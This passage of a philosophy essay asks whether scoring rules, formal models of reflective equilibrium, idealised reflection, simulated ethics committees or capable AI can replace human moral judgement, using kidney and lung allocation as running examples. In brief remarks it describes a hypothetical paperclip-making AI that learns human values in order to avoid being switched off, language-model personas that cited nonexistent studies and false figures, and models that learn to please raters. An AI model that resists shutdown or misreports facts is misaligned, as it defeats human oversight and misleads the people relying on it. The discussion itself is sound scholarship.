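Very short and very tall candidates get points for height because lungs have to fit the chest, and fewer donor lungs fit theirs. Candidates with antibodies that rule out many donors get points for immune sensitivity.

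A committee of the network chose the weights over several years. It asked transplant professionals, patients and members of the public to compare goals two at a time and say how much more important one was than the other. Researchers also worked out what weights the old rules implied and simulated how different sets of weights would affect deaths and transplants. The committee used these results to draft a proposal, asked for public comments and revised it before the network's board approved it in December 2021. None of the surveys or simulations fixed the final numbers, so the committee had to decide, for example, how much survival after a transplant should count compared with the risk of dying without one.

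In the first months, transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell. But candidates with type O blood did worse than others. They can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, whereas type O lungs can go to anybody. The old rules protected them by offering lungs first to candidates with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced this protection with a few extra points, which a candidate of another type could outweigh by being slightly sicker. More type O lungs therefore went to people who could also have used lungs from donors of other blood types. From 27 September 2023, the network gave type O candidates more points.

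This clash was easier to resolve than Oregon's. The committee had already accepted that candidates shouldn't lose out because of their biology, and blood type was already on the list. Only the number of points was wrong. Because the score's aims were public and the network counted transplants for each group, the network found and corrected the fault in little more than six months. A panel of doctors who ranked patients by intuition might have disadvantaged the same people for years without anyone being able to show it.

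The network still had to think of comparing candidates by blood type and decide that unequal transplant rates between those groups were unfair. It wouldn't have judged every inequality unfair, since the score deliberately gives children a better chance than adults. The waiting-list figures also can't show what happens to people who never reach the list because no doctor refers them.

The network had planned to move other organs to similar scores. By 2025 it had set aside the kidney version to deal first with kidneys going to patients out of turn. Better weights would not have solved that problem, which arose because people were not following the ranking.

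### Fitting the model to the answer

Repeated revision gives a committee many chances to get the answer it already wanted. Suppose the chair wants A to have the kidney. The chair doesn't need to falsify anything, because there are at least three defensible ways to count dependants and three ways to adjust years of life for quality: not at all, for B's bone disease only, or for both patients because both will have poor health. With the hospital's weights unchanged, B's lead over A in the nine combinations is as follows.

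| | Years unadjusted | B's years at 0.8 | Both patients' years at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dependant counts | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Dependants count as yes or no | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Dependants don't count | −2 | −4 | −1 |

A chair who favours A has six versions to choose from, and one who favours B has three. Either can defend the chosen version with a respectable argument, and may sincerely believe that argument. Once the committee adopts the version, a surgeon will see only a list of weights and two scores. Regulators can do the same with cost-benefit analysis if they start with the rule they want and search for plausible numbers that make it the best one.

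Even an honest committee may have the wrong goal when it revises the model. *How to not do decision theory backwards* rejects the goal of finding the model that best reproduces someone's intuitions about what to choose in a set of problems, even when those intuitions are strong and come from careful reflection. It extends the objection to reflective equilibrium when people use it this way. The essay is about theories of rational choice, but its objection also applies here, because a committee that changes the rule whenever it dislikes a verdict can never learn anything from the rule.

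Ignoring verdicts about cases would be worse. Oregon's commissioners had a principle that sounded reasonable, and the ranking of appendectomies revealed what was wrong with it. It seems better to let a verdict raise a doubt about the model, but to require a further reason before changing the model. If the committee's verdict is that C shouldn't come first, a further reason would be that a kidney which gives a patient only one more year can do little for any dependant. That reason applies to every patient with a short life expectancy, including parents of one child whom the committee would have liked to help, so the members can't use it to remove C alone. They should write the reason down before they calculate whom it favours.

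Testing the rule on fresh cases is another safeguard. Suppose the committee has judged 100 past cases and uses 70 of them to adjust the rule. After many changes, the rule agrees with the committee's judgements in 68 of the 70, or 97%. If it agrees in only 18 of the remaining 30, or 60%, the changes have mostly captured peculiarities of the first 70 cases, which statisticians call overfitting. If the committee then changes the rule to fix the 12 disagreements, it will need new cases to test the result. Even a good score on fresh cases shows only that the rule predicts the committee's judgements, including any prejudices its members share.

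Sensitivity analysis, which tests how the answer changes when the inputs do, makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. The managing director had hired Phillips to speed up the board's decision and guided his staff towards agreement on the probabilities, so a suspicious board member could have thought the tree was built to support the new design. The best protection was that doubters could enter their own figures and see that the new design still won. Sen recommends working with ranges of weights for a similar reason. If every weight anyone could reasonably accept gives the same answer, the committee needn't agree on an exact one. B's lead over A fails this test because it changes sign within the table, so an honest report to the surgeon would describe the two patients as too close to separate.

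The committee can also make the opposite mistake and adjust its judgements to fit the model. After several years of seeing 1.5 points beside each dependant, surgeons may come to feel that this is what a dependant is worth. Sen raises a similar difficulty about large public projects, which can change the values of the people they affect. It is then unclear whether to evaluate the project by people's earlier values or their later ones, and Sen says he has no great solution. If members record their judgements before they see the scores, a new score can't shape the judgement meant to test it, although past scores will still have an influence. Adding members who have never used the rule would also help.

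### When to stop

Phillips's two practical tests for when a committee should stop revising are whether anyone has a new intuition and whether the person responsible still feels uneasy. These tests are better suited to deciding whether a group is ready to act than to showing that it has the right answer. A tired committee has few new intuitions, and one made up entirely of parents may never feel uneasy about points for dependants.

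Charlton and DiStefano offer a test that outsiders can apply. They expect a health service's policy and its decisions to clash from time to time, because new cases force people to reconsider what they accepted before, but they treat a persistent clash as a warning. If surgeons keep overriding the kidney rule for patients who care for a disabled relative, and the hospital neither changes the rule nor tells them to stop, something is wrong even if nobody has yet identified it. Charlton and DiStefano accept that an institution could be coherent and still immoral, so the absence of such clashes proves less. They have more confidence in coherence when the people who produce it are impartial and bring a wide range of experience.

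Rawls doubted whether anyone could reach full reflective equilibrium. If he was right, a committee that waits for it before allocating kidneys will never allocate any. This is less troubling if an ethical theory is seen as a procedure for learning, which summarises the moral judgements people have made so far and determines how they will respond to new ones. Because people will be revising the theory all their lives, they should assess it partly by how it changes under the conditions they expect to meet, and not just by the verdicts it gives today.

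Moral theories differ in how they respond to new evidence. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, can respond at once to a new estimate of those effects. But a bad estimate can lead her to do something terrible, and other people may find it hard to rely on her. Someone who follows fixed rules is more predictable and better protected against clever arguments for an exception, but she may ignore evidence against a rule until it builds into a crisis. Someone who tries to cultivate virtues usually changes gradually, but may settle for whatever her own community admires. No approach is best in every situation. Frequent recalculation works better when measurements are good, and firm rules work better when people are strongly tempted to cheat.

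This view explains why a committee can reasonably act on a rule that it expects to change, but not what makes a change an improvement. A committee that slowly came to favour patients with influential friends would also be updating its rule in response to new cases, and it might feel less unease each year. To count the lung network's correction as learning and this change as corruption, people need some view of what the points ought to achieve. They can revise that view too, but they can't derive it from the fact that a rule has changed.

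A hospital could combine two of these ways of learning. It would keep the weights fixed between reviews, so that no surgeon could adjust them for a patient she liked. At each review it would look at who had received kidneys, which verdicts surgeons had overridden and why, and whether the recorded reasons for the weights still seemed right. It could stop revising for now when the remaining disagreements affected only cases too close to call, or when further delay would harm patients more than a better rule would help them. It should also decide in advance what would trigger an early review, such as a group's transplant rate falling well behind or several overrides for the same reason. The first review should come within months of the rule's introduction, because candidates with type O blood fell behind that quickly.

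## Modelling the process of reflection itself

When the kidney rule put patient C first, the committee had to decide, without a formula, whether to change the rule or its own judgement. A defender of the substitution view can answer that we should model the person who reflects on the choice between patients, rather than the choice itself. A model that started from someone's first judgements and predicted where careful reflection would lead could supply the considerations, weights and revisions that have to come from outside the kidney rule.

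### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a version of reflective equilibrium that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and a fixed list of which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, whether they concern single cases or general principles. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

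- Account is how closely her commitments match what the theory implies.
- Systematicity is how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- Faithfulness is how far she has kept the commitments she started with.

The total score is

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

where the three weights add up to 1. This is the additive rule again, applied to a person's moral outlook instead of to patients.

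The person first holds her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest total. She then holds that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest total. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example with four sentences:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
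2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save five workmen.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The fourth sentence, the strict principle, implies the first and third and contradicts the second. The person begins by accepting the first three, and the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Applying the formulas of Beisbart and colleagues gives these scores:

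| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She adopts the strict principle as her theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| She uses her three judgements as her theory instead | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| She adopts the strict principle, then changes her mind about diverting the trolley | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

Each measure is 1 − x², where x is zero if there is nothing to penalise. For account, each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply carries a penalty of 1, and each implication she hasn't accepted carries a penalty of 0.3. The strict principle contradicts one commitment and implies one sentence she hasn't accepted, so the penalties total 1.3. Dividing by the four sentences gives an x of 0.325, and account is 0.894. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences they imply. For faithfulness,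 x is the number of original commitments she has dropped or denied, divided by four.

She therefore adopts the strict principle in the first step. In the second, she accepts everything it implies and gives up her view that the bystander may divert the trolley, after which further steps change nothing.

Swapping the weights on systematicity and faithfulness leads her to the opposite view of the trolley. Using her three judgements as her theory now scores 0.972 in the first step, against 0.942 for the strict principle. She then rejects the strict principle, which raises the total to 0.975, and the process stops. Adopting the strict principle and giving up the judgement about the trolley would have scored 0.978, but she would have to change her theory and her commitments together, and the procedure changes only one at a time. So users of the model have to decide whether to trust the outlook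 the procedure stops at or the one with the highest score.

The result also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose someone adds a fifth, saying that people may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people but may not otherwise kill to save others. It implies the first three sentences and contradicts the strict principle. With the original weights, the person now adopts the new principle, keeps all three of her judgements and reaches a perfect total of 1. In the first run she changed her mind about the trolley because nobody had thought of a principle that fitted all her judgements, and the calculation can only choose from the sentences it is given.

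### Where the process ends

Beisbart and colleagues proved that their process always stops, because no step can lower the total and a finite pool allows only a finite number of outlooks. This gives it an advantage over a committee that keeps reopening the same question. But the proof assumes that the pool never changes, and people who reflect keep hearing new arguments. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* raises the possibility that a real person might reach different final judgements depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or might never settle.

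To test where the process stops, Beisbart and colleagues started it from 500 random sets of commitments on a pool of seven sentences and their negations. In 95% of the runs, it reached the highest possible score. Of those runs, 75% also reached what they call a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. With 500 random sets of weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

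Freivogel used the same model to study whether people who reflect well end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting points. Just over half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, while the rest could lead to more than one because the process breaks ties at random. When each starting point in a pair led to only one full equilibrium, both led to the same one just 27% of the time.

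Two people can hold different views without contradicting each other, so compatibility is a weaker test than complete agreement. Among the pairs that Freivogel compared, the share that could accept each other's commitments without contradiction rose from 7% before the process of reflection to 31% after it. However, 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

Critics of reflective equilibrium sometimes claim that it can justify anything. Freivogel tested this by running all 2,186 starting points on each of 30 sets of relations. In a typical set, about 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, but they ended in only about 22 different outlooks. So the process rules out most combinations of judgements. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in another. If moral reflection works like this, someone can learn from it that her views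 don't fit together, but she may not learn which of them to give up.

Real moral views are less random than these sentences, so people may agree more often than the simulations suggest, though they may also agree less often. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates people who consider cases one at a time and compare each with a rule, which consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a person can ignore the intuition, change the typical case, change the limit or come back to the case later. In groups of ten who started with different rules, nearly everyone reached a different equilibrium. Even people who started with the same rule, had the same intuitions and saw the cases in the same order could reach different equilibria, because they resolved conflicts differently.

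One member of the kidney committee might cap the points for dependants because of patient C while another kept the rule unchanged, and the two would then judge later cases differently. The simulated groups diverged further when they had more intuitions, because they had more conflicts to resolve.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people never talk to each other, and the researchers suspect that discussion would lead to more agreement. They point out that courts already coordinate by following earlier decisions. But agreement reached this way may depend on which case came to court first, so it is weaker evidence that the judges have found the right answer.

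### Who sets the weights

Some philosophers object that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it lets people keep their prejudices. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, whether it does so depends on the weight given to faithfulness. If faithfulness gets all the weight, nobody ever has to change her mind. Lowering the weight makes people more likely to give up a prejudice, but also a sound judgement that fits badly with a neat theory.

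Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways to choose the weights without settling on one. Philosophers could look for weights that produce the results they expect from good reflection, but then the choice depends on their existing idea of good reflection. The weights could instead vary with the topic, or each person could set her own. The last option makes it easy to fit the model to almost any change of mind, but gives little guidance to someone unsure whether to change her mind.

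Freivogel chose his weights by searching for a combination that often produced full equilibria. This was sensible, because he wanted to compare the process's best results, but it doesn't show that people ought to care 5.5 times as much about account as about faithfulness. Freivogel and Cacean later tested four versions of the model under many settings in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024). They found that its behaviour depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, so they couldn't recommend one version for general use.

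The measures also ignore what the sentences mean. Replacing the judgements about trolleys with judgements about which races deserve medical care would leave the scores unchanged, as long as the logical relations stayed the same. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a fuller model could include background theories and let people hold some commitments more firmly than others. That could help a well-informed person give up a racist view. But someone would first have to put the relevant facts into the model and decide that her firmest commitments deserved extra weight rather than extra suspicion.

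### Reflection under ideal conditions

Another proposal is to ask what a person would value if she could reflect under much better conditions. Making this precise requires specifying an environment for reflection and a strategy for using it.

In one such environment, the hospital director stays in a comfortable house by a lake while the outside world is paused. She has unlimited time and an AI adviser that knows every school of philosophy. She can question simulated philosophers, or have copies of herself live in poverty or grow up in another culture and report what they come to value. Her strategy covers which experiments she runs, which reports she trusts and when she stops. At the end she writes down her values precisely, and these count as what she really values.

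This explains what it means for her to be wrong about her own values, without assuming that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If she now gives each dependant 1.5 points but would choose 0.8 after all this reflection, 1.5 was a mistake by her own standards. Indirect normativity makes the idea more formal by defining a utility function as whatever a precisely specified process of reflection would produce, so people can refer to the result before anyone has carried out the process.

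Unlimited time to think doesn't by itself settle what to value. Kanwal and colleagues compare real reasoners with an imaginary "unbounded moral agent" that takes account of every affected being and every consequence of an action. They define moral regret as the loss from falling short of this ideal. But they hold the moral objective fixed, so the unbounded agent works out perfectly how to achieve an aim it has been given. The director, however, is in the house by the lake partly to find out what her aims should be.

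The details of her stay could change the answer. If she spends years alone, loneliness may affect her judgement. If she brings friends, she may want to impress them or come to share their values. She might find an argument convincing only because she heard it before its best objection. The experiments could also change her so much that she would no longer trust the person who writes down the values. Even her concern for the sick might feel less urgent with no patients waiting outside.

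She also has to choose how open-minded to be. If she avoids firm convictions for as long as possible, she is more likely to learn something that overturns her present views, but she may never reach a conclusion. Protecting some convictions from the start would make it easier to finish, but one of them may be a mistake. Earlier generations were confident about moral views that most people now find appalling, which is a good reason not to protect too many.

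### Carlsmith's objection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in an essay on the limits of idealised values. Different procedures for idealising a person can give different answers, and she needs a basis for treating one as authoritative. Choosing that basis is already a judgement about what to value. Carlsmith accepts that people can be wrong about how to achieve what they care about, and that they can give their hypothetical selves' views more or less authority. But he denies that those selves can tell a person what to value unless she chooses to let them. He thinks she has to create her values to some extent, often before the ideal conditions arrive.

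One reply is that every reasonable version of the stay by the lake might lead the director to the same values, in which case the choice among them would hardly matter. People who believe in a moral truth that good reflection tends to discover have some reason to expect this. Carlsmith allows for it when he says that strong empirical assumptions could change his conclusion. But nobody has run these procedures, and the simulations of reflective equilibrium provide only limited support for expecting them to agree.

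The director could instead choose a procedure by her own standards. She might trust a version of herself who had heard more arguments, and distrust one who had taken a drug that made every argument seem convincing. She could rule out many bad procedures this way without first settling all of morality, but several good ones would probably remain. If she then tried to work out which of her standards she would keep after ideal reflection, she would first have to choose a procedure.

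A more modest reply is that reflection may leave some of the director's values undecided. She can rely on any result that all the procedures she trusts share. If they all put the weight on dependants above 1, patient B gets the kidney whichever procedure she uses. If some put it above 1 and others below, her idealised values don't settle the matter, and she has to decide herself or toss a coin. This seems the best reply, because it keeps much of what makes idealised reflection attractive without assuming that it always gives one answer. However, it turns the ideal into a source of advice, and the director has to decide which procedures deserve her trust.

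Also, choosing a procedure is probably not always easier than choosing values directly. Most people have more experience deciding whether to keep a promise than judging what a thousand years of simulated lives would do to their character. If the director is entitled to judge the effects of those simulated lives, she may sometimes be entitled to judge whether to keep a promise. She can still put off a conclusion when she expects to learn something important.

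### A simulated ethics committee

Groups make many decisions, and software can imitate their discussions too. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which language models play the members of an ethics committee. Each persona has a text file that people can inspect and edit, which lists its moral commitments, usual questions and reading list. The personas make opening statements, answer one another and vote in a secret ballot. The system records every prompt and reply, so anyone can replay the debate.

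In the test case, a hospital has too few ventilators for its COVID patients. ADEPT's designer ran the debate with two panels of six. Both included an intensive care nurse, a disability-rights advocate, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist, who judges policies by their results. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who stresses caring relationships. The second panel replaced these two with a legal specialist and a Kantian, who stresses duty.

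| Policy | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Treat those most likely to survive, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's outlook worsens | Consequentialist, nurse | None |
| Rank by likely survival, and break ties with a lottery slightly favouring deprived areas and health workers | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, consequentialist, nurse, legal specialist |
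| Allocate once, and withdraw a ventilator only if treatment becomes futile | None | Virtue ethicist, Kantian |
| As the first policy, with extra points for essential workers | None | None |

The lottery won by four votes to two both times, but three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes. On the second panel, the legal specialist argued that moving ventilators between patients risked breaking British law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The nurse then supported the lottery, as did the consequentialist after considering lawsuits, staff distress and a loss of public trust. The virtue ethicist joined the Kantian in opposing any withdrawal of a ventilator from one patient to benefit another.

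The records show that the lottery had different supporters with different reasons, though the two results alone might suggest that the choice of members made little difference. Those differences would matter if the hospital later wanted to change the policy. A reader could also use the records to check the legal argument, which is important because the personas sometimes cited nonexistent studies or gave false figures, and a persuasive error could change votes as easily as a good point.

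Two debates aren't enough to show how much of the change came from swapping the members. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some votes might have changed if the first panel had met again. A hospital could run each panel many times and compare the results. If the lottery won under almost every combination of members, it would be harder to attribute the result to the choice of members.

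Even then, someone would have to write the personas and decide whose views they represented. The account of ADEPT acknowledges that some injustices might never come up if, for example, no persona spoke for indigenous patients. It presents the system as a laboratory for examining disagreements rather than a way to reach a final answer. Used this way, ADEPT gives a real committee arguments it might have missed and leaves the committee to judge them.

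### The regress argument

These proposals all leave someone with choices about how the reflection should go. That suggests a general argument against replacing reflection with a model of it:

1. A model of reflection depends on choices about how to reflect.
2. Someone has to make those choices and decide whether to accept the results.
3. Doing this responsibly takes reflection.
4. If a second model does that reflection, the same points apply to the second model.

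So however many models people add, some reflection always remains outside them.

The third premise is too strong, because the same regress threatens human reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone using reflective equilibrium must first ask which judgements to allow into the process. A person can't examine every standard she uses before using any of them. If an unexamined starting point deprived a procedure of all authority, her reflection would have no authority. It seems more reasonable to let her rely on a standard until she has some reason to doubt it, and a defender of the substitution view can say the same about a model.

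A person who starts to doubt her standards can make that doubt part of her reflection, but in the model of Beisbart and colleagues, nothing that happens during a run can cast doubt on the weight of 0.35 for systematicity. A programmer could add a formula to adjust the weights, but that formula would have fixed settings of its own. A system with more general abilities might be able to question all its settings, though whether it would then recognise what matters depends on intelligence as well as on modelling.

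The regress doesn't end if the director's procedure recommends its own use. That result is better than a recommendation to abandon the procedure, but a bad procedure could produce it too. For example, a person who gives all the weight to faithfulness will keep every commitment she began with, including any commitment to giving faithfulness all the weight.

A better way to end the regress is to endorse a procedure once, rather than every time it is used. The kidney committee could examine a model of reflection, argue about its weights, test it on cases that weren't used to build it and agree to use it for small changes to the points system. The members could then use the model to settle questions within those limits. They would have reflected on the procedure in advance, so the regress doesn't rule out replacing reflection with a model in this way. But it does limit the model's authority to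 questions for which the committee had good reason to trust it.

Those limits will sometimes be unclear. Suppose the model's conclusion is that the hospital should sell kidneys to the highest bidder. If the members reject every conclusion they dislike, they can never use the model to correct their own views, but if they accept every conclusion, they commit themselves to something they may never have considered when they approved the procedure. They could agree beforehand on faults that would discredit a result, such as a false claim about the law or a conclusion that changes with the order of the arguments. Finding one would then justify rejecting the sale of kidneys on grounds other than their dislike of it. But they might also find a fault that nobody had listed, and they would need to reflect again to recognise it.

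### Fixing values and letting them change

People who endorse a procedure also have to decide how much of it may change later. If the hospital permanently fixes the weight on dependants at 1.5, it can never correct a mistake in that number. But if it lets a model revise everything, including the standards for revision, the rule could gradually come to reflect values that nobody on the original committee would accept. Each change might look small, and it would meet the model's latest standards.

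Probability theory has a close parallel to the first risk. Bayes' rule says how to update the probability of a theory *T* after seeing evidence *E*:

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E)

If someone starts out certain of the theory, P(T) is 1 and P(E) equals P(E given T), so her updated probability for the theory is 1 whatever she observes. Likewise, if a model assigns probability 1 to its initial moral values, no evidence could correct them if they were wrong. The opposite risk is updating the model on the wrong evidence, such as surgeons' choices that its own scores have already influenced.

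One way to reduce both risks is to hold fixed only the conditions people need to keep thinking about morality. For very powerful AI systems, these might include keeping major decisions reversible, recording the reasons for every change, preventing any single person or machine from deciding everything, and leaving room for people to live by different values. Within those limits, the system would stay uncertain between moral views and revise its views only as far as new experience or argument required. The hospital could likewise let the weights change while guaranteeing regular reviews, a public record of the reasons, and the power to restore an earlier rule.

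People who disagree about dependants could probably agree on these guarantees more easily than on a number. But the guarantees are moral choices too. The hospital can't reverse a transplant, so it has to decide which of its decisions need to be reversible. Someone must also decide what counts as moral evidence. A patient's complaint, a philosopher's argument and a surgeon's unease might all qualify, or might all express the same prejudice. A guarantee that keeps good values from drifting could also keep a bad rule in place, if changing the rule required the consent of the people who benefit from it.

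## Whether intelligence is enough to recognise human values

A hospital could try to avoid all these choices by giving the patients' files to a highly intelligent AI system and asking it who ought to get the kidney. If the system can prove hard theorems, perhaps it can also work out what people value. This hope rests on abstract intelligence, meaning a general ability to reason and solve problems, apart from any upbringing, feeling or concern for others. (The phrase isn't an established technical term.)

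Intelligence alone doesn't reveal what people value. A brilliant reasoner that had never met a human being or read anything a human wrote could calculate from the files that patient B has waited three years longer than patient A. It couldn't deduce that people think the longer wait gives B a claim, because a species that doesn't care about queues is logically possible. It would have to learn this by studying people, and although its intelligence would help it learn from fewer examples, it would still need some.

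### Predicting, noticing and caring

Recognising human values may mean predicting what people will judge. Given the usual form for A and B, a machine that can do this forecasts that 73% of surgeons would choose B. It may also mean noticing what matters in a case where nobody has labelled it. Given A's whole medical record, such a machine picks out a nurse's remark on page 212 that A's sister has asked about donating a kidney. It could also mean that the machine cares, so that it tells the hospital about the sister although nobody asked and it gains nothing.

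People can have one of these abilities without the others. A pollster can predict how the public would allocate a kidney without understanding the reasons for that choice. A swindler may notice that a neighbour is lonely and take advantage of it. A new volunteer may care about every patient on the ward but fail to notice that one of them can't read the consent form.

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong put forward in work on AI safety, holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett quote Armstrong's version, that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He makes exceptions for goals that are too complex to be feasible or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He illustrates the thesis by asking how good at chess a computer would have to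 be before it began to feed the hungry. In Bostrom's example, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips becomes more dangerous as its intelligence grows, because it gets better at turning everything, including people, into paperclips.

The thesis is about what an intelligent system cares about, and it leaves open how well the system would predict and notice what people value. The paperclip maker might become an expert on human values, since people will try to switch it off if it offends them too early. The thesis also allows intelligence and good behaviour to go together in practice. Myers and Everett cite evidence that the more capable AI models now in use tend to agree more closely with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to the safety training that companies add, and say that a capable model without it doesn't show the same agreement.

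Some philosophers have thought that intelligence leads to goodness. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant based morality on reason. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, respect the basic rights of other agents. Moral realists, who think that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, can argue that a more intelligent agent will find it easier to discover these facts, and that anyone who grasps a moral reason is moved by it.

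The second step faces a difficulty because some psychopaths seem to understand moral norms well without caring about them. A realist can answer that these psychopaths can recite the norms but don't really grasp them. But if grasping a moral reason includes being moved by it, excellent answers to moral questions can't show that a system has grasped any moral reasons, because a psychopath could give the same answers. The hospital would then need evidence about the system's motives as well as its intelligence, just as it would if the orthogonality thesis were true.

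### Whether noticing takes feeling

McDowell thought that people learn moral concepts against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life. One can argue from this that a machine without feelings will be bad at noticing what matters. A silence, a joke and an expensive present can all be unkind, though they have nothing in common that a camera could record. They are alike in how they feel to the person on the receiving end. Someone who has never felt hurt could memorise a list of unkind acts, but wouldn't know how to extend it. Perhaps nobody can fully appreciate what five years of dialysis are like without having been through something similar.

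The reply is that a system that has read millions of accounts of unkindness might recognise a new kind of unkindness without ever having felt hurt. Novels, diaries, complaints, court judgments and letters to advice columns record what hurts people and why. People also learn about experiences they haven't had. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that scarlet is closer to orange than to blue, and a childless surgeon can learn why parents are afraid of dying.

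This reply seems right about what is possible, but the written record has gaps. People write more about what surprises or upsets them than about what everyone takes for granted, and some people hardly write at all. Training that rewards a model for answers human raters like adds another problem, because the model may learn what the raters approve of, including their mistakes. Experiments could partly settle how much a system can learn despite these problems.

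### What language models do with a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave nine language models the same choices between patients that earlier studies had given to people. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was younger or drank less. They did worse when the patients differed only in how many relatives depended on them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. The models also weighed features differently from people. In one test, 289 people compared every pair among eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had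 had cancer. Many of the models put drinking first. Some gave one feature lexical priority, meaning that the other features could never outweigh it, which few people would accept for features like these. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

The researchers also used the pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study. The models agreed with people when one patient clearly had the stronger case, but when people disagreed, most models often chose the patient the majority had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. If they weighed A and B the same way, they would lean towards A.

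The models were also more decisive. In the first set of 14 choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of a model's answers over repeated runs. This comparison is a little unfair, because a crowd's answers vary more than one surgeon's would if she answered the same questions 60 times. The researchers reply that a hospital would probably consult one system again and again, so what matters is how much that system's answers vary. The stronger evidence is that the models hardly ever tossed a coin when allowed to, though people often did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

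The models might still be able to predict people's choices, because the researchers asked them which patient to choose, not which patient most people would choose. A model's choices could differ from people's even if it could predict that people care about waiting. To test prediction more directly, the researchers trained four smaller models on 30 choices by each of 132 people and tested them on 10 further choices by the same people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. But a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients' features, got 78% after learning from the same choices, without any concept of kidneys, children or death. Predicting answers to a form with three entries evidently takes very little intelligence, so good predictions are weak evidence that a system recognises what matters.

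### Finding what matters

Most tests of moral ability in language models have the same weakness as the kidney form. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that tested this ability between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of people recruited online. Only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Almost all the papers supplied cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out. The reviewers counted only one that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

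In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare testing morality by verdicts to testing mathematical ability by how well a system predicts people's answers. A system that copied every common human error would get full marks on that mathematics test. They therefore asked six models to list the relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help.

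In their first experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers, without a reference answer, and said which was better on each of the five tasks. The second experiment used 12 new cases, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. It had 586 judges and also included answers from professional philosophers. The table shows how often a judge would prefer a model's list of relevant features to a member of the public's, calculated from the published estimates using the logit formula. "No clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

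| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four of the six models beat the public when the relevant facts were easy to find. When the models had to look for those facts, none beat the public and three did worse. The models were about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions in both experiments, which suggests that noticing the relevant facts was the harder part for them.

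The size of the gap is uncertain. The new cases were unfamiliar as well as cluttered, so the models may have lost an advantage they had from reading the published cases during training. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each case, so both the models' success in the first experiment and their failures in the second understate how well they compare with the average human answer. The results also depend on the judges, who didn't prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's on any of the tasks, either because philosophers have no special skill at this or because the judges couldn't recognise it.

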